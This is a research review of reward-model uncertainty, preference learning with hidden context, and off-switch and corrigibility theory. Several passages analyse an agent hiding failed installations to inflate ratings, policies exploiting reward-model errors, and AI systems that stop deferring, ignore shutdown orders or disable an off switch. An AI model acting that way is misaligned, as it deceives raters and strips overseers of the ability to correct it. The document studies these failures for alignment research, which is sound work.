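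This result is less direct evidence about error ranking than the correlation is, because a label can be unhelpful even when the uncertainty is real. Zhao and Jun (2026) explain why in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Suppose the score gap between two responses is between +1 and +5 in one comparison and between −0.5 and +0.7 in another. The first gap is more uncertain, but the same response wins across its whole interval, while either response could win in the second comparison. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated gap from half the interval's width. This gives −1 for the first comparison and 0.5 for the second, so their method selects the second for labeling.

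They also construct a case with $d$ unrelated comparisons, where one has a small true gap $\epsilon$ and the others have a gap of 1. A rule that considers only width needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels to get every winner right, while their rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared selection rules on a larger scale. Thirty language models wrote responses to each prompt, an ensemble of reward heads estimated their scores and uncertainties, and a rule picked two responses for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers then used the resulting data to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model. The table gives the gains over the starting model on a reward-model benchmark and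 on the average of four language-model benchmarks:

| How the rule picked the pair | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.339 | 0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for fine-tuned models as insignificant. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked no better than choosing at random for reward models and worse for fine-tuning, much as in 2022. The best rule for reward models also used uncertainty, but only to estimate how large the gap between two responses might be.

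Zhao and Jun would ask about near-ties, while the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues favors large gaps. Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair, whereas Melikidze and colleagues score the trained models on benchmarks. Melikidze and colleagues argue that comparisons between two similarly strong answers provide a noisier training signal.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report the most positive result in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy while collecting labels in small batches, and used an ensemble of reward heads to choose which of the policy's new responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained with conventional RLHF on 200,000. A larger reward model simulated the labels.

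Disagreement can't account for all of the tenfold saving, because the system also updated its policy and reward model after every batch and added a small constant to the training signal to keep performance from collapsing. The contrast with Gleave and Irving's 2022 result may also be partly because their ensemble, unlike this system, could choose only from existing pairs of summaries. They had warned that this limit might understate the value of choosing.

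### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, tested newer models and more ways of estimating uncertainty. It compared an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian last layer. Each method started from either Qwen 3, a family of general-purpose language models, or Skywork reward models, versions of Qwen 3 fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. After training on one of three preference datasets, the models predicted preferences on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

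The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when trained on one of the datasets. The starting model mattered more. Both methods use features from a frozen network, and they did much better with Skywork's features. With Qwen 3's, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adjust the network itself.

Calibration errors were fairly small, with predicted and actual preference rates usually differing by less than 10 percentage points on average. *RewardUQ* also checked whether actual rates fell outside the predicted bounds, and the average violation was usually below 4 points. Small violations can simply reflect wide bounds, since no actual rate can fall outside bounds of 0% and 100%.

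To compare methods, *RewardUQ* therefore uses a score that also considers confidence. It calls a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. With $T$ correct predictions and $F$ wrong ones, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ are confident, the score is

$$\frac{C_T}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F + 0.2T}$$

Consider three reward models that each make 100 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones:

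| Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 70 | 5 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.65 |

The model in the bottom row is confident about everything, so it has no useful uncertainty estimate, yet it gets the highest score. A developer who wanted to avoid confident mistakes would choose the model in the top row. *RewardUQ* filters out poorly calibrated settings before it ranks the rest, but a well-calibrated model with no error bars could pass that filter. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model tends to be more uncertain when it is wrong.

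Scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in the larger ones. Smaller models mostly predicted preferences near 50% and were slightly overconfident in stronger predictions. Violated bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on Qwen 3 at 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of policy training.

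### What a search does to calibration

Calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of responses, and optimizing the policy changes that set. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can therefore predict the preference data well without the optimized policy behaving well.

Suppose one in 1,000 ordinary responses contains a pattern the reward model badly overrates. The model gives these responses a 95% chance of beating a reference answer, when the true chance is 20%. On ordinary held-out responses, this adds less than 0.001 to the average calibration error. But in best-of-n with 1,000 samples, 63% of prompts will have at least one such response. If one of these responses gets the highest score whenever any are present, the average error on the selected responses is at least 0.47, even though the reward model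 hasn't changed.

Disagreement among reward models may not reveal the errors that a search can exploit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides the errors of several judges into a part that shifts their average and a part that makes them disagree. A search for responses with a high average score can exploit only the first part, because the second cancels out. For example, if two reward models give scores of 3 and 1 to a response whose true score is 0, the average overrates it by 2. If they give 1 and −1 to another response whose true score is 0, the average is correct, but the disagreement is the same. Disagreement can still serve as a warning if both parts tend to be large for the same responses, such as those far from the training data.

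### Tests on shifted and optimized responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether uncertainty in a reward-model ensemble predicts response quality. They trained two reward models on a gold model's labels, changing only the random seed, and compared the models' uncertainty with the gold score. On ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so uncertainty was almost unrelated to quality. They then trained a policy to find responses that one reward model scored well and the other scored badly. On those responses the correlation was −0.70, so responses with higher uncertainty were usually worse. They conclude that extreme uncertainty is a useful warning, but that penalizing uncertainty throughout training may mostly add noise.

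The −0.70 figure probably overstates how well disagreement alone predicts reward-model error. The uncertainty measure is $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, with $\lambda$ usually above 1, so a low score from the second model raises it even when the gap between the two scores stays the same. With $\lambda = 2$, scores of 2 and 0 give an uncertainty of 2, while scores of 3 and 1 give only 1. The search also couldn't find responses that both models overrate, which an ordinary policy might find.

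Other tests use *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution by its chance of leading to a correct answer. Researchers can estimate the true chance by having a language model finish the solution many times. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that these reward models overestimate this chance, especially on harder problems and when a weaker language model writes the solution.

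Part of this error comes from a change of policy rather than a lack of data, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates it from the reward model's own mistakes. Suppose the policy that generated the training data succeeds 80% of the time from a certain step, but the current policy succeeds only 50% of the time. A reward model that predicts 80% has learned its data perfectly and is still off by 30 points. An ensemble of such models would agree on 80%. Recalibration can help. In *Know What You Don't Know*, it brought the average error close to zero across several language models and datasets, though an average can hide larger individual errors.

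*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides a counterexample to the worry about optimization. It trained a language model against a judge's probability that each answer was correct, then checked all 25,600 answers from each run against an answer key. The judge's calibration held up as the policy changed, and it scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the policy never gained by exploiting its errors. However, the test covered only one judge's probabilities on questions with known answers, and the policy was small (1.7 billion parameters) and had only 100 training steps in which to find the judge's mistakes.

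## Whether ensemble disagreement is uncertainty about human values

The tests of error ranking used the raters' choices, or an answer key, as the ground truth. A reward model could predict those choices perfectly and still reward a policy for the wrong behavior, because raters don't always choose what they want.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A is two weeks, which is confident and wrong. Answer B is a few days at most, with some caveats, and is right. A developer could be unsure about four things:

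- **How raters would label the answers.** Perhaps no rater has ever compared anything like them.
- **How raters differ.** Some people want a short answer, and others want the caveats.
- **How the labels relate to what raters want.** A rater who picks A presumably wants to avoid food poisoning but doesn't know the facts.
- **What people would want on reflection.** A rater might knowingly prefer confident answers to reliable ones, then drop that preference after thinking about it.

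Ensemble disagreement addresses the first of these. *RewardUQ* defines the uncertainty it measures as arising from limited human feedback, so more feedback should remove that uncertainty.

### What more labels do to an ensemble

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, but 90% would prefer B if they knew the facts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels put A about 0.85 points ahead, when informed raters would put it 2.2 points behind. The reward model is therefore wrong by about 3 points. If each ensemble member trains on its own resample of $n$ labels for comparisons like this one, the members' estimates of the gap have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{0.21\,n}$:

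| Labels | Spread of the members' estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 3.0 |

More labels make every member of the ensemble assign a higher probability to A being better. The ensemble is working correctly, since it accurately predicts how raters will label these answers. But a penalty on disagreement shrinks toward zero, so it doesn't stop the policy from learning to tell people that rice keeps for two weeks.

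Real ensembles may never agree this closely, but their remaining disagreement may have nothing to do with human values. The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* were small heads on one frozen network, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total. All ten learned from the same labels, so their differences came from training, not from differences among raters.

The same thing happens when raters want opposite things. Suppose 60% want blunt feedback on their writing and 40% want gentle feedback. With enough labels, every ensemble member learns to score blunt feedback 0.41 points higher. The score would be the same if every rater only slightly preferred blunt feedback, so it doesn't show that there are two groups. With a KL weight of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both kinds equally often, the best policy gives blunt feedback 98% of the time, and 40% of people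 nearly always get feedback they dislike. Ensemble disagreement is still close to zero, because the members have all learned nearly the same score.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be the rater's identity, her mood, a mistake she tends to make, or the instructions she was following.

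*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that when comparisons cover all pairs equally and data is unlimited, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to the other responses. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot asks students whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students come from high-income families and lose 1 point of value by seeing it, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Showing the information is worth 1.2 points on average, but only 20% of students prefer it, so the reward model ranks showing it below not showing it.

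The reward model can also rank responses wrongly when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C:

| Share of raters | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5.5 | 1.45 | 0.45 |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, which matches the order of the averages. But B beats C every time and A 45% of the time, so its average win rate is 72.5%, while A beats B and C only 55% of the time each. The reward model therefore ranks B first.

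No method can always recover the averages from these comparisons. If the grant information were worth 2 points to low-income students instead of 10, showing it would leave students 0.4 points worse off on average, yet every student would still vote as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem persists even with unlimited comparisons. But if hidden context acts like well-behaved noise that affects every response alike, the reward model ranks responses in the same order as their average values.

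Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students here. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering instead to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Choosing between these policies is partly a moral decision, and training ensemble members on the same comparisons builds the same choice into all of them.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

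Hidden context is information the rater has and the reward model lacks. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, where the AI observes everything but the rater observes only part of it. Russell and Dragan, who helped develop assistance games, are co-authors.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software, and the rater judges its work from a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log contains no message about a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the package or hid a failed installation. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure will value the empty log at −0.6. That is much better than the −5 for a visible failure, so the agent learns to hide its failures. Every member of an ensemble would learn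 the same score of −0.6, because that is the value the rater gives the empty log.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that does best on such ratings isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults, which they call deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the policy leads raters to overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its work. For example, an agent overjustifies if it fills the log with details nobody wants to read, just to prove it installed something. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

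A developer who knew what raters believed when they saw each log could correct for the effect of those beliefs on their feedback. Lang and colleagues built such beliefs into the learning method in a small test with simulated raters. The modified method found the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback in that case was too ambiguous to determine the reward.

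The ambiguity arises because a rater who can't distinguish two outcomes can only reveal her average value for them. Suppose the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely. If she rates that log 4, she might value both outcomes at 4, or she might value suppressing errors at 10 and leaving them visible at −2. Collecting more ratings would not reveal which is true. Without this ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), works out when the ambiguity disappears, but it too assumes that the developer already knows how raters form their beliefs.

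### Values that no amount of data can identify

Some ambiguity remains even if the person sees everything and the learner has the right model of how she chooses. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue the reward functions that even unlimited data could not distinguish, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the AI stays in the same environment, because the same behavior is best under all the remaining candidates.

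The choice between reward functions that fit the same behavior can matter a great deal when the environment changes. Suppose a robot watches a commuter take a bus that is late half the time. Her choice depends only on the average value of the ride, so she might value an on-time bus and a late one at 4 each, or at 10 and −2. If the robot plans her route in a city where the bus is late 90% of the time, the ride is worth 4 under the first reward function and −0.8 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a broad class of data sources, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the environment behaves differently.

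*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), drops the assumption that the learner knows how people choose. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which includes all her biases and turns the reward function into behavior. The learner sees only the behavior. If she picks the wrong answer about rice, she may value accuracy but be easily impressed by confidence, or she may value confidence and choose well. She may even want to be misinformed and choose well for that goal. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Whatever it does, an AI with no assumptions about the planner could therefore lose at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

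Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this problem can't be solved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with such problems. A full account of someone's values and biases is enough to work out what she will do, so it is at least about as complex as her behavior. A much simpler explanation is that she values doing exactly what she does and makes no mistakes. Another is that she values nothing and acts out of habit. An explanation that reverses all her values and makes her systematically bad at pursuing them is also about as simple as the true one.

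The argument about simplicity is only semi-formal, since it depends on measuring complexity in a "reasonable" computer language. But the conclusion that behavior alone doesn't determine values is hard to avoid. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about values or biases that it can't derive from observation. People seem to share many of these, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model also makes a normative assumption, that the response people choose more often is the one they value more, so it treats any mistake shared by most raters as a preference.

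### When disagreement is a useful warning anyway

An ensemble can still draw attention to unsettled values, because people are often undecided about new questions. If a user asks whether to let a chatbot imitate her late father, the preference data may contain little on the subject, and she may not know what she wants. Ensemble members would probably disagree, and asking her to decide would be sensible no matter why they disagree.

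Either kind of uncertainty can also occur without the other. If labelers have compared thousands of answers about abortion, the ensemble may agree on how to score them even though people disagree about abortion. The members may also disagree about an answer involving an unusual file format, when all that matters is whether the answer works.

Most evidence on how often ensemble disagreement matches human disagreement comes from outside RLHF. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares disagreement among image classifiers with disagreement among people. The match was closer on FER+, a dataset of facial expressions whose training labels came from majority votes by several people, than on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs whose training labels did not. The paper advises practitioners to check the match on data with several labels per item before relying on model disagreement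 as a sign of human disagreement. Most preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so a developer would have to collect more labels to run this check.

### Building disagreement that represents people

For the spread of scores to represent differences among people, the developer has to train for that. Siththaranjan and colleagues use *distributional preference learning*, which trains one network to predict a distribution of values for each response. They emphasize that the distribution represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it can stay wide even with unlimited labels.

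They tested it on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which in the reward model's input. One version of the network attributed 11% of the variation in value to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 23% on the harmlessness labels alone, and 47% on both together, so it had detected the mixture from the labels.

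They then checked how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful:

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
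| Distributional, average value | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring each response by the low end of its distribution roughly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with the ordinary model, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. This is a rare case where pessimistic scoring reflects a conflict between two things people want. The test measured only the reward models' choices, not the behavior of a policy trained against them.

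Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that when a reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response, comparisons between responses can't determine the scale of either the rewards or the disagreement. If two responses' mean rewards differ by 1 point and their standard deviations are 0.6 and 0.8, the model predicts an 84% preference for the response with the higher mean. It makes the same prediction if the difference and both standard deviations are ten times larger.

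Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels for individual responses, which record whether the response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and a response clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. They report better reward models and trained policies on four datasets with divided preferences. However, they took the extra labels from other reward models and language-model judges, so the scale of the estimated disagreement depends partly on those systems' outputs.

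Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, instead aim for an ensemble in which the share of members that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. They train each new member on the error left by the earlier ones, then readjust the members' weights. Developers can train a separate policy for each member and show users a range of answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

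Halpern and colleagues trained eight ensemble members on each of four datasets. Two to four members were enough to match the raters' votes better than any single reward function that votes for one response in each pair. When raters split 70–30, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.09, while two members weighted 70% and 30% can match the split exactly. This baseline is weak in one respect, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 70% preference, but that model can't provide two coherent points of view to train policies on. One of the four datasets used model scores instead of human votes.

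An ensemble can match the votes without recovering the groups of people who cast them. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair of answers splits 50–50, as it also would if half ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. The natural compromise is everyone's second choice, which is B in the first population and A in the second. Halpern and colleagues therefore look for any ensemble that fits the votes and don't claim to recover the true groups. They also warn that reflecting the population's votes may be the wrong goal on highly contested questions, where a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer.

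In the rice example, their ensemble would give about 70% of its weight to members that prefer the wrong answer. This disagreement doesn't shrink with more labels, but it measures how raters vote, not how likely they are to be mistaken.

An ensemble could represent that doubt if its members were trained under different assumptions about human error. One member might treat the labels as accurate and score the wrong answer 0.85 points ahead. Another might subtract 1.5 points for a confident tone, on the assumption that raters overvalue it by that much, and score the same answer 0.65 points behind. The members would then disagree no matter how many labels the developer collected, and a pessimistic rule could take that disagreement into account. Members could also reflect different moral theories, for instance if some were trained on labels from raters who judge white lies by their consequences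 and others on labels from raters who apply a rule against deception. In both cases, the developer has to choose the assumptions and their weights, because the labels don't determine either.

### Whether a Bayesian posterior escapes the problem

Assistance games and inverse reward design treat the reward function as a hidden cause of what people do, so they have room for the possibility that people choose badly. Whether they use it depends on the hypotheses they start with. Here are three about the raters who compared the answers on rice:

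| Hypothesis | Share choosing the wrong answer | Share after checking the facts |
|---|---|---|
| They value accuracy and recognize it | 30% | 30% |
| They value confidence | 70% | 70% |
| They value accuracy but mistake confidence for it | 70% | 30% |

If 70 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer, the odds of the second hypothesis over the first increase by a factor of more than 500 trillion. An AI that considered only those two would be as certain, and as wrong, as the ensemble. If it also considered the third, it would stay unsure whether people value confidence or accuracy, because both explanations fit the votes equally well, and it would have a reason to ask some raters to look up the answer before choosing. A developer using RLHF could pay for the same checks, but disagreement among reward models wouldn't prompt anyone to run them.

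The extra question works because of the normative assumption that people's choices are closer to what they want after they check the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to assistance games as much as to RLHF, and updating a posterior on more behavior cannot avoid it.

An AI that allows for human mistakes can still infer the wrong values if it expects the wrong kind of mistake. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that assuming the wrong type of irrationality harms reward inference far more than the irrationality itself does. A short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she never noticed a larger one further off. A learner that expects only random errors will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to her. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who can't judge the cheaper of two products on its merits.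 A robot that doesn't realize this will infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot updates strongly toward the opposite of the person's true reward function.

It is less clear how accurate a human model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small bias in the human model, if chosen adversarially, can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. If those assumptions hold for real people, better models of human psychology would steadily improve what an AI learns about human values.

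The fourth kind of uncertainty is harder for these methods to represent. In the original assistance game, the human knows the true reward parameter $\theta$ from the start, so she has nothing to learn about her own values. A designer could instead define $\theta$ as what the human would want after careful reflection, but then the human wouldn't know $\theta$ either, and the AI would need a model of how her present choices relate to conclusions she hasn't reached.

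## When an uncertain agent stops deferring

The first promise of value uncertainty was that an AI unsure what people want would leave decisions to them. The off-switch theorem guarantees this if the person deciding never makes a mistake. People do make mistakes, so whether the AI defers depends on how many they can make before it would do better by ignoring them.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to a person with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise. She knows which it is, but with probability $e$ she chooses wrongly, blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. If the AI acts without asking, it expects $10p - 10(1-p)$, or $10(2p-1)$. If it waits, it gains 10 when she correctly allows a good action and loses 10 when she mistakenly allows a bad one:

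$$10\,p\,(1-e) - 10\,(1-p)\,e = 10\,(p-e)$$

When $p$ is above one half, acting is better than switching off, so the agent waits only if waiting is better than acting. This requires $p - e > 2p - 1$, or $e < 1-p$.

| AI's confidence $p$ | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the AI stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
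| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The threshold, $1-p$, is also the chance that the AI's own best guess is wrong, so in this gamble the AI defers only to someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it would alone. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reduces the off-switch game to two probabilities, one for the AI's belief about the action and one for the human's rationality.

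### Noisy humans

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this problem with the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would use an off switch badly, so giving the child one would be irresponsible.

For their analysis, they assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action worth $U$ with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where $\beta$ now measures how noisy her choices are. With $\beta = 1$, she allows an action worth 1 point 73% of the time and one worth 5 points 99% of the time. If the AI's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

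$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(U)\big] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $C$ is the event that she overrules the AI's best guess. The first term is what the AI gains because her choices depend on $U$. The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly they depend on it, and the gain is larger when the AI is more uncertain. The second term is what the AI would lose if she overruled it at random.

An earlier example had a belief with mean 1 and a perfectly rational human, and the incentive was positive at both levels of uncertainty. With $\beta = 1$, it changes sign:

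| Standard deviation of the AI's belief | First term | Second term | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | +0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −0.23 |

If the AI is certain of $U$, the first term is zero and only the loss remains, so it has no reason to wait for anyone who might err.

A designer might respond by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that it strengthens the AI's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The AI was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the true posterior.

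### Which mistakes matter

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops the convenient assumptions of normal distributions and this particular kind of noise. When a person has only two options, her mistaken choice is the one a rational person with the opposite preferences would make. The paper therefore models her as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes reversed, so the analysis covers any belief and any pattern of mistakes.

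The AI's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability $p$ that the action is good, the average gain $G$ if it is, the average loss $L$ if it isn't, and how often she chooses correctly in each case. Let $b$ be the chance that she blocks a bad action and $m$ the chance that she mistakenly blocks a good one. Waiting beats acting when the harm she prevents exceeds the benefit she throws away:

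$$(1-p)\,b\,L \;>\; p\,m\,G$$

Deference is more robust when a mistake would be very harmful. At 95% confidence, the AI in the ±10 gamble defers as long as the human's error rate is below 5%. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, that threshold rises to about 34%.

The type of mistake a supervisor makes also matters. Suppose the stakes are ±10 again and the AI is 90% confident. A nervous supervisor blocks every bad action but also 30% of the good ones, while a careless supervisor allows every good action but also 30% of the bad ones. The expected value is 8 if the AI acts alone, 8.7 if it waits for the careless supervisor, and only 6.3 if it waits for the nervous one. A confident AI would therefore accept supervision from the careless person and bypass the nervous one, although most people who wanted an off switch would probably give it to the nervous one.

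### Mistakes in the AI's own model

The AI makes all these calculations with its own estimates. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), those estimates are wrong because a programmer made a mistake.

In his example, an AI chooses between a safe route worth 1 and a risky route worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the human knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the AI's code makes it value the risky route at $2 + 52\theta$. That is at least 2 whatever $\theta$ is, so nothing the human tells the AI about $\theta$ can change its choice. If she orders it to shut down partway, it carries on, because it values being off at zero. There is a 5% chance that the code is faulty and $\theta$ is 1. This reduces the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the AI can achieve at best.

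This AI is uncertain about $\theta$ and has the right prior over it, but its uncertainty doesn't cover what went wrong. Carey notes that a mistaken prior can cause the same problem.

The usual reply, which Russell also makes, is to keep the prior broad so that the AI never rules out the values people actually have. That would fix the sign error if the AI gave some probability to both signs. But Carey argues that the AI would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Programmers would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors.

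Testing the model first doesn't fully solve the problem. Smitha Milli and colleagues had proposed in 2017 that an AI obey every order for a trial period, then act independently only if its model had predicted the orders well. Carey describes an AI that confuses two actions. Suppose it treats "shut down" and "carry on" as the same action, and carries on whenever it chooses that action. It will predict every order perfectly during the trial, then ignore every order to shut down.

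Watching people may not correct a bad prior either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there can be a limit to how confident an AI becomes in the true goal when the person's best action for that goal is also a best action for another. For example, a person may want an omelette when the AI is 95% sure she wants a cake. If getting out the eggs is the only sensible first step for either dish, the AI will still be 95% sure after seeing her do it. She would have to do something that distinguishes the two goals, even if it was a slightly worse way to start cooking.

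Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, call misspecification a real problem but observe that any method can fail if implemented wrongly. For this reason, the objection didn't lead researchers to abandon assistance games. This is a fair defense of the research program, but it is less reassuring about an off switch, because people need one most when another part of the system has already failed.

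### When the AI has learned all it can

An AI could also stop deferring because it has learned a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. An AI in an assistance game values a person's decision for the information it carries. Once the AI has learned everything it can from people, it gains no new information from their decisions and has no reason to let them overrule it.

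An AI can stop deferring quickly. Suppose it starts out 60% confident that an action is good, then sees three independent hints that it is, each from a source that is right 70% of the time. Its confidence rises to 95%, and the highest error rate it will tolerate from the person falls from 40% to 5%, even though the person's judgement hasn't changed. After six such hints, it tolerates about 0.4%. The AI might even disable its off switch in order to collect the hints first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the AI's sources of information as well as on its calibration.

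Defenders of assistance games can accept most of this. An AI that is justifiably confident should defer less, as with the toddler in the car. Suppose an AI is 95% confident that an action is good, and the person it would ask errs 10% of the time. If that confidence is justified, acting alone gains her 0.5 points on average compared with asking. But if such actions are good only 60% of the time, acting alone is worth 2 points on average and asking is worth 5, so acting alone leaves her 3 points worse off.

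She would therefore want the AI to keep asking if there were more than a one-in-seven chance that it was overconfident in this way. An AI that allowed for that chance would agree, because its overall confidence would drop to 90% or less. They disagree when the AI can't detect its overconfidence. An AI that has become sure of something false can't tell itself apart from one that has correctly learned what people want, and both will explain the person's objection as one of her mistakes. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when combined with Carey's, because a fully updated AI with a good model does little harm.

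### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each player some private information. Russell is a co-author, so this objection comes from within the research program.

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her AI assistant has received some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

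| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. Her best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 1.75. This is the unique best pair of policies, even though the person is perfectly rational and the assistant is unsure whether the code will work.

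The obvious remedy is for the assistant to tell her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer. An AI can also always defer if the person already knows everything it knows. It never needs to ask if it knows everything she does.

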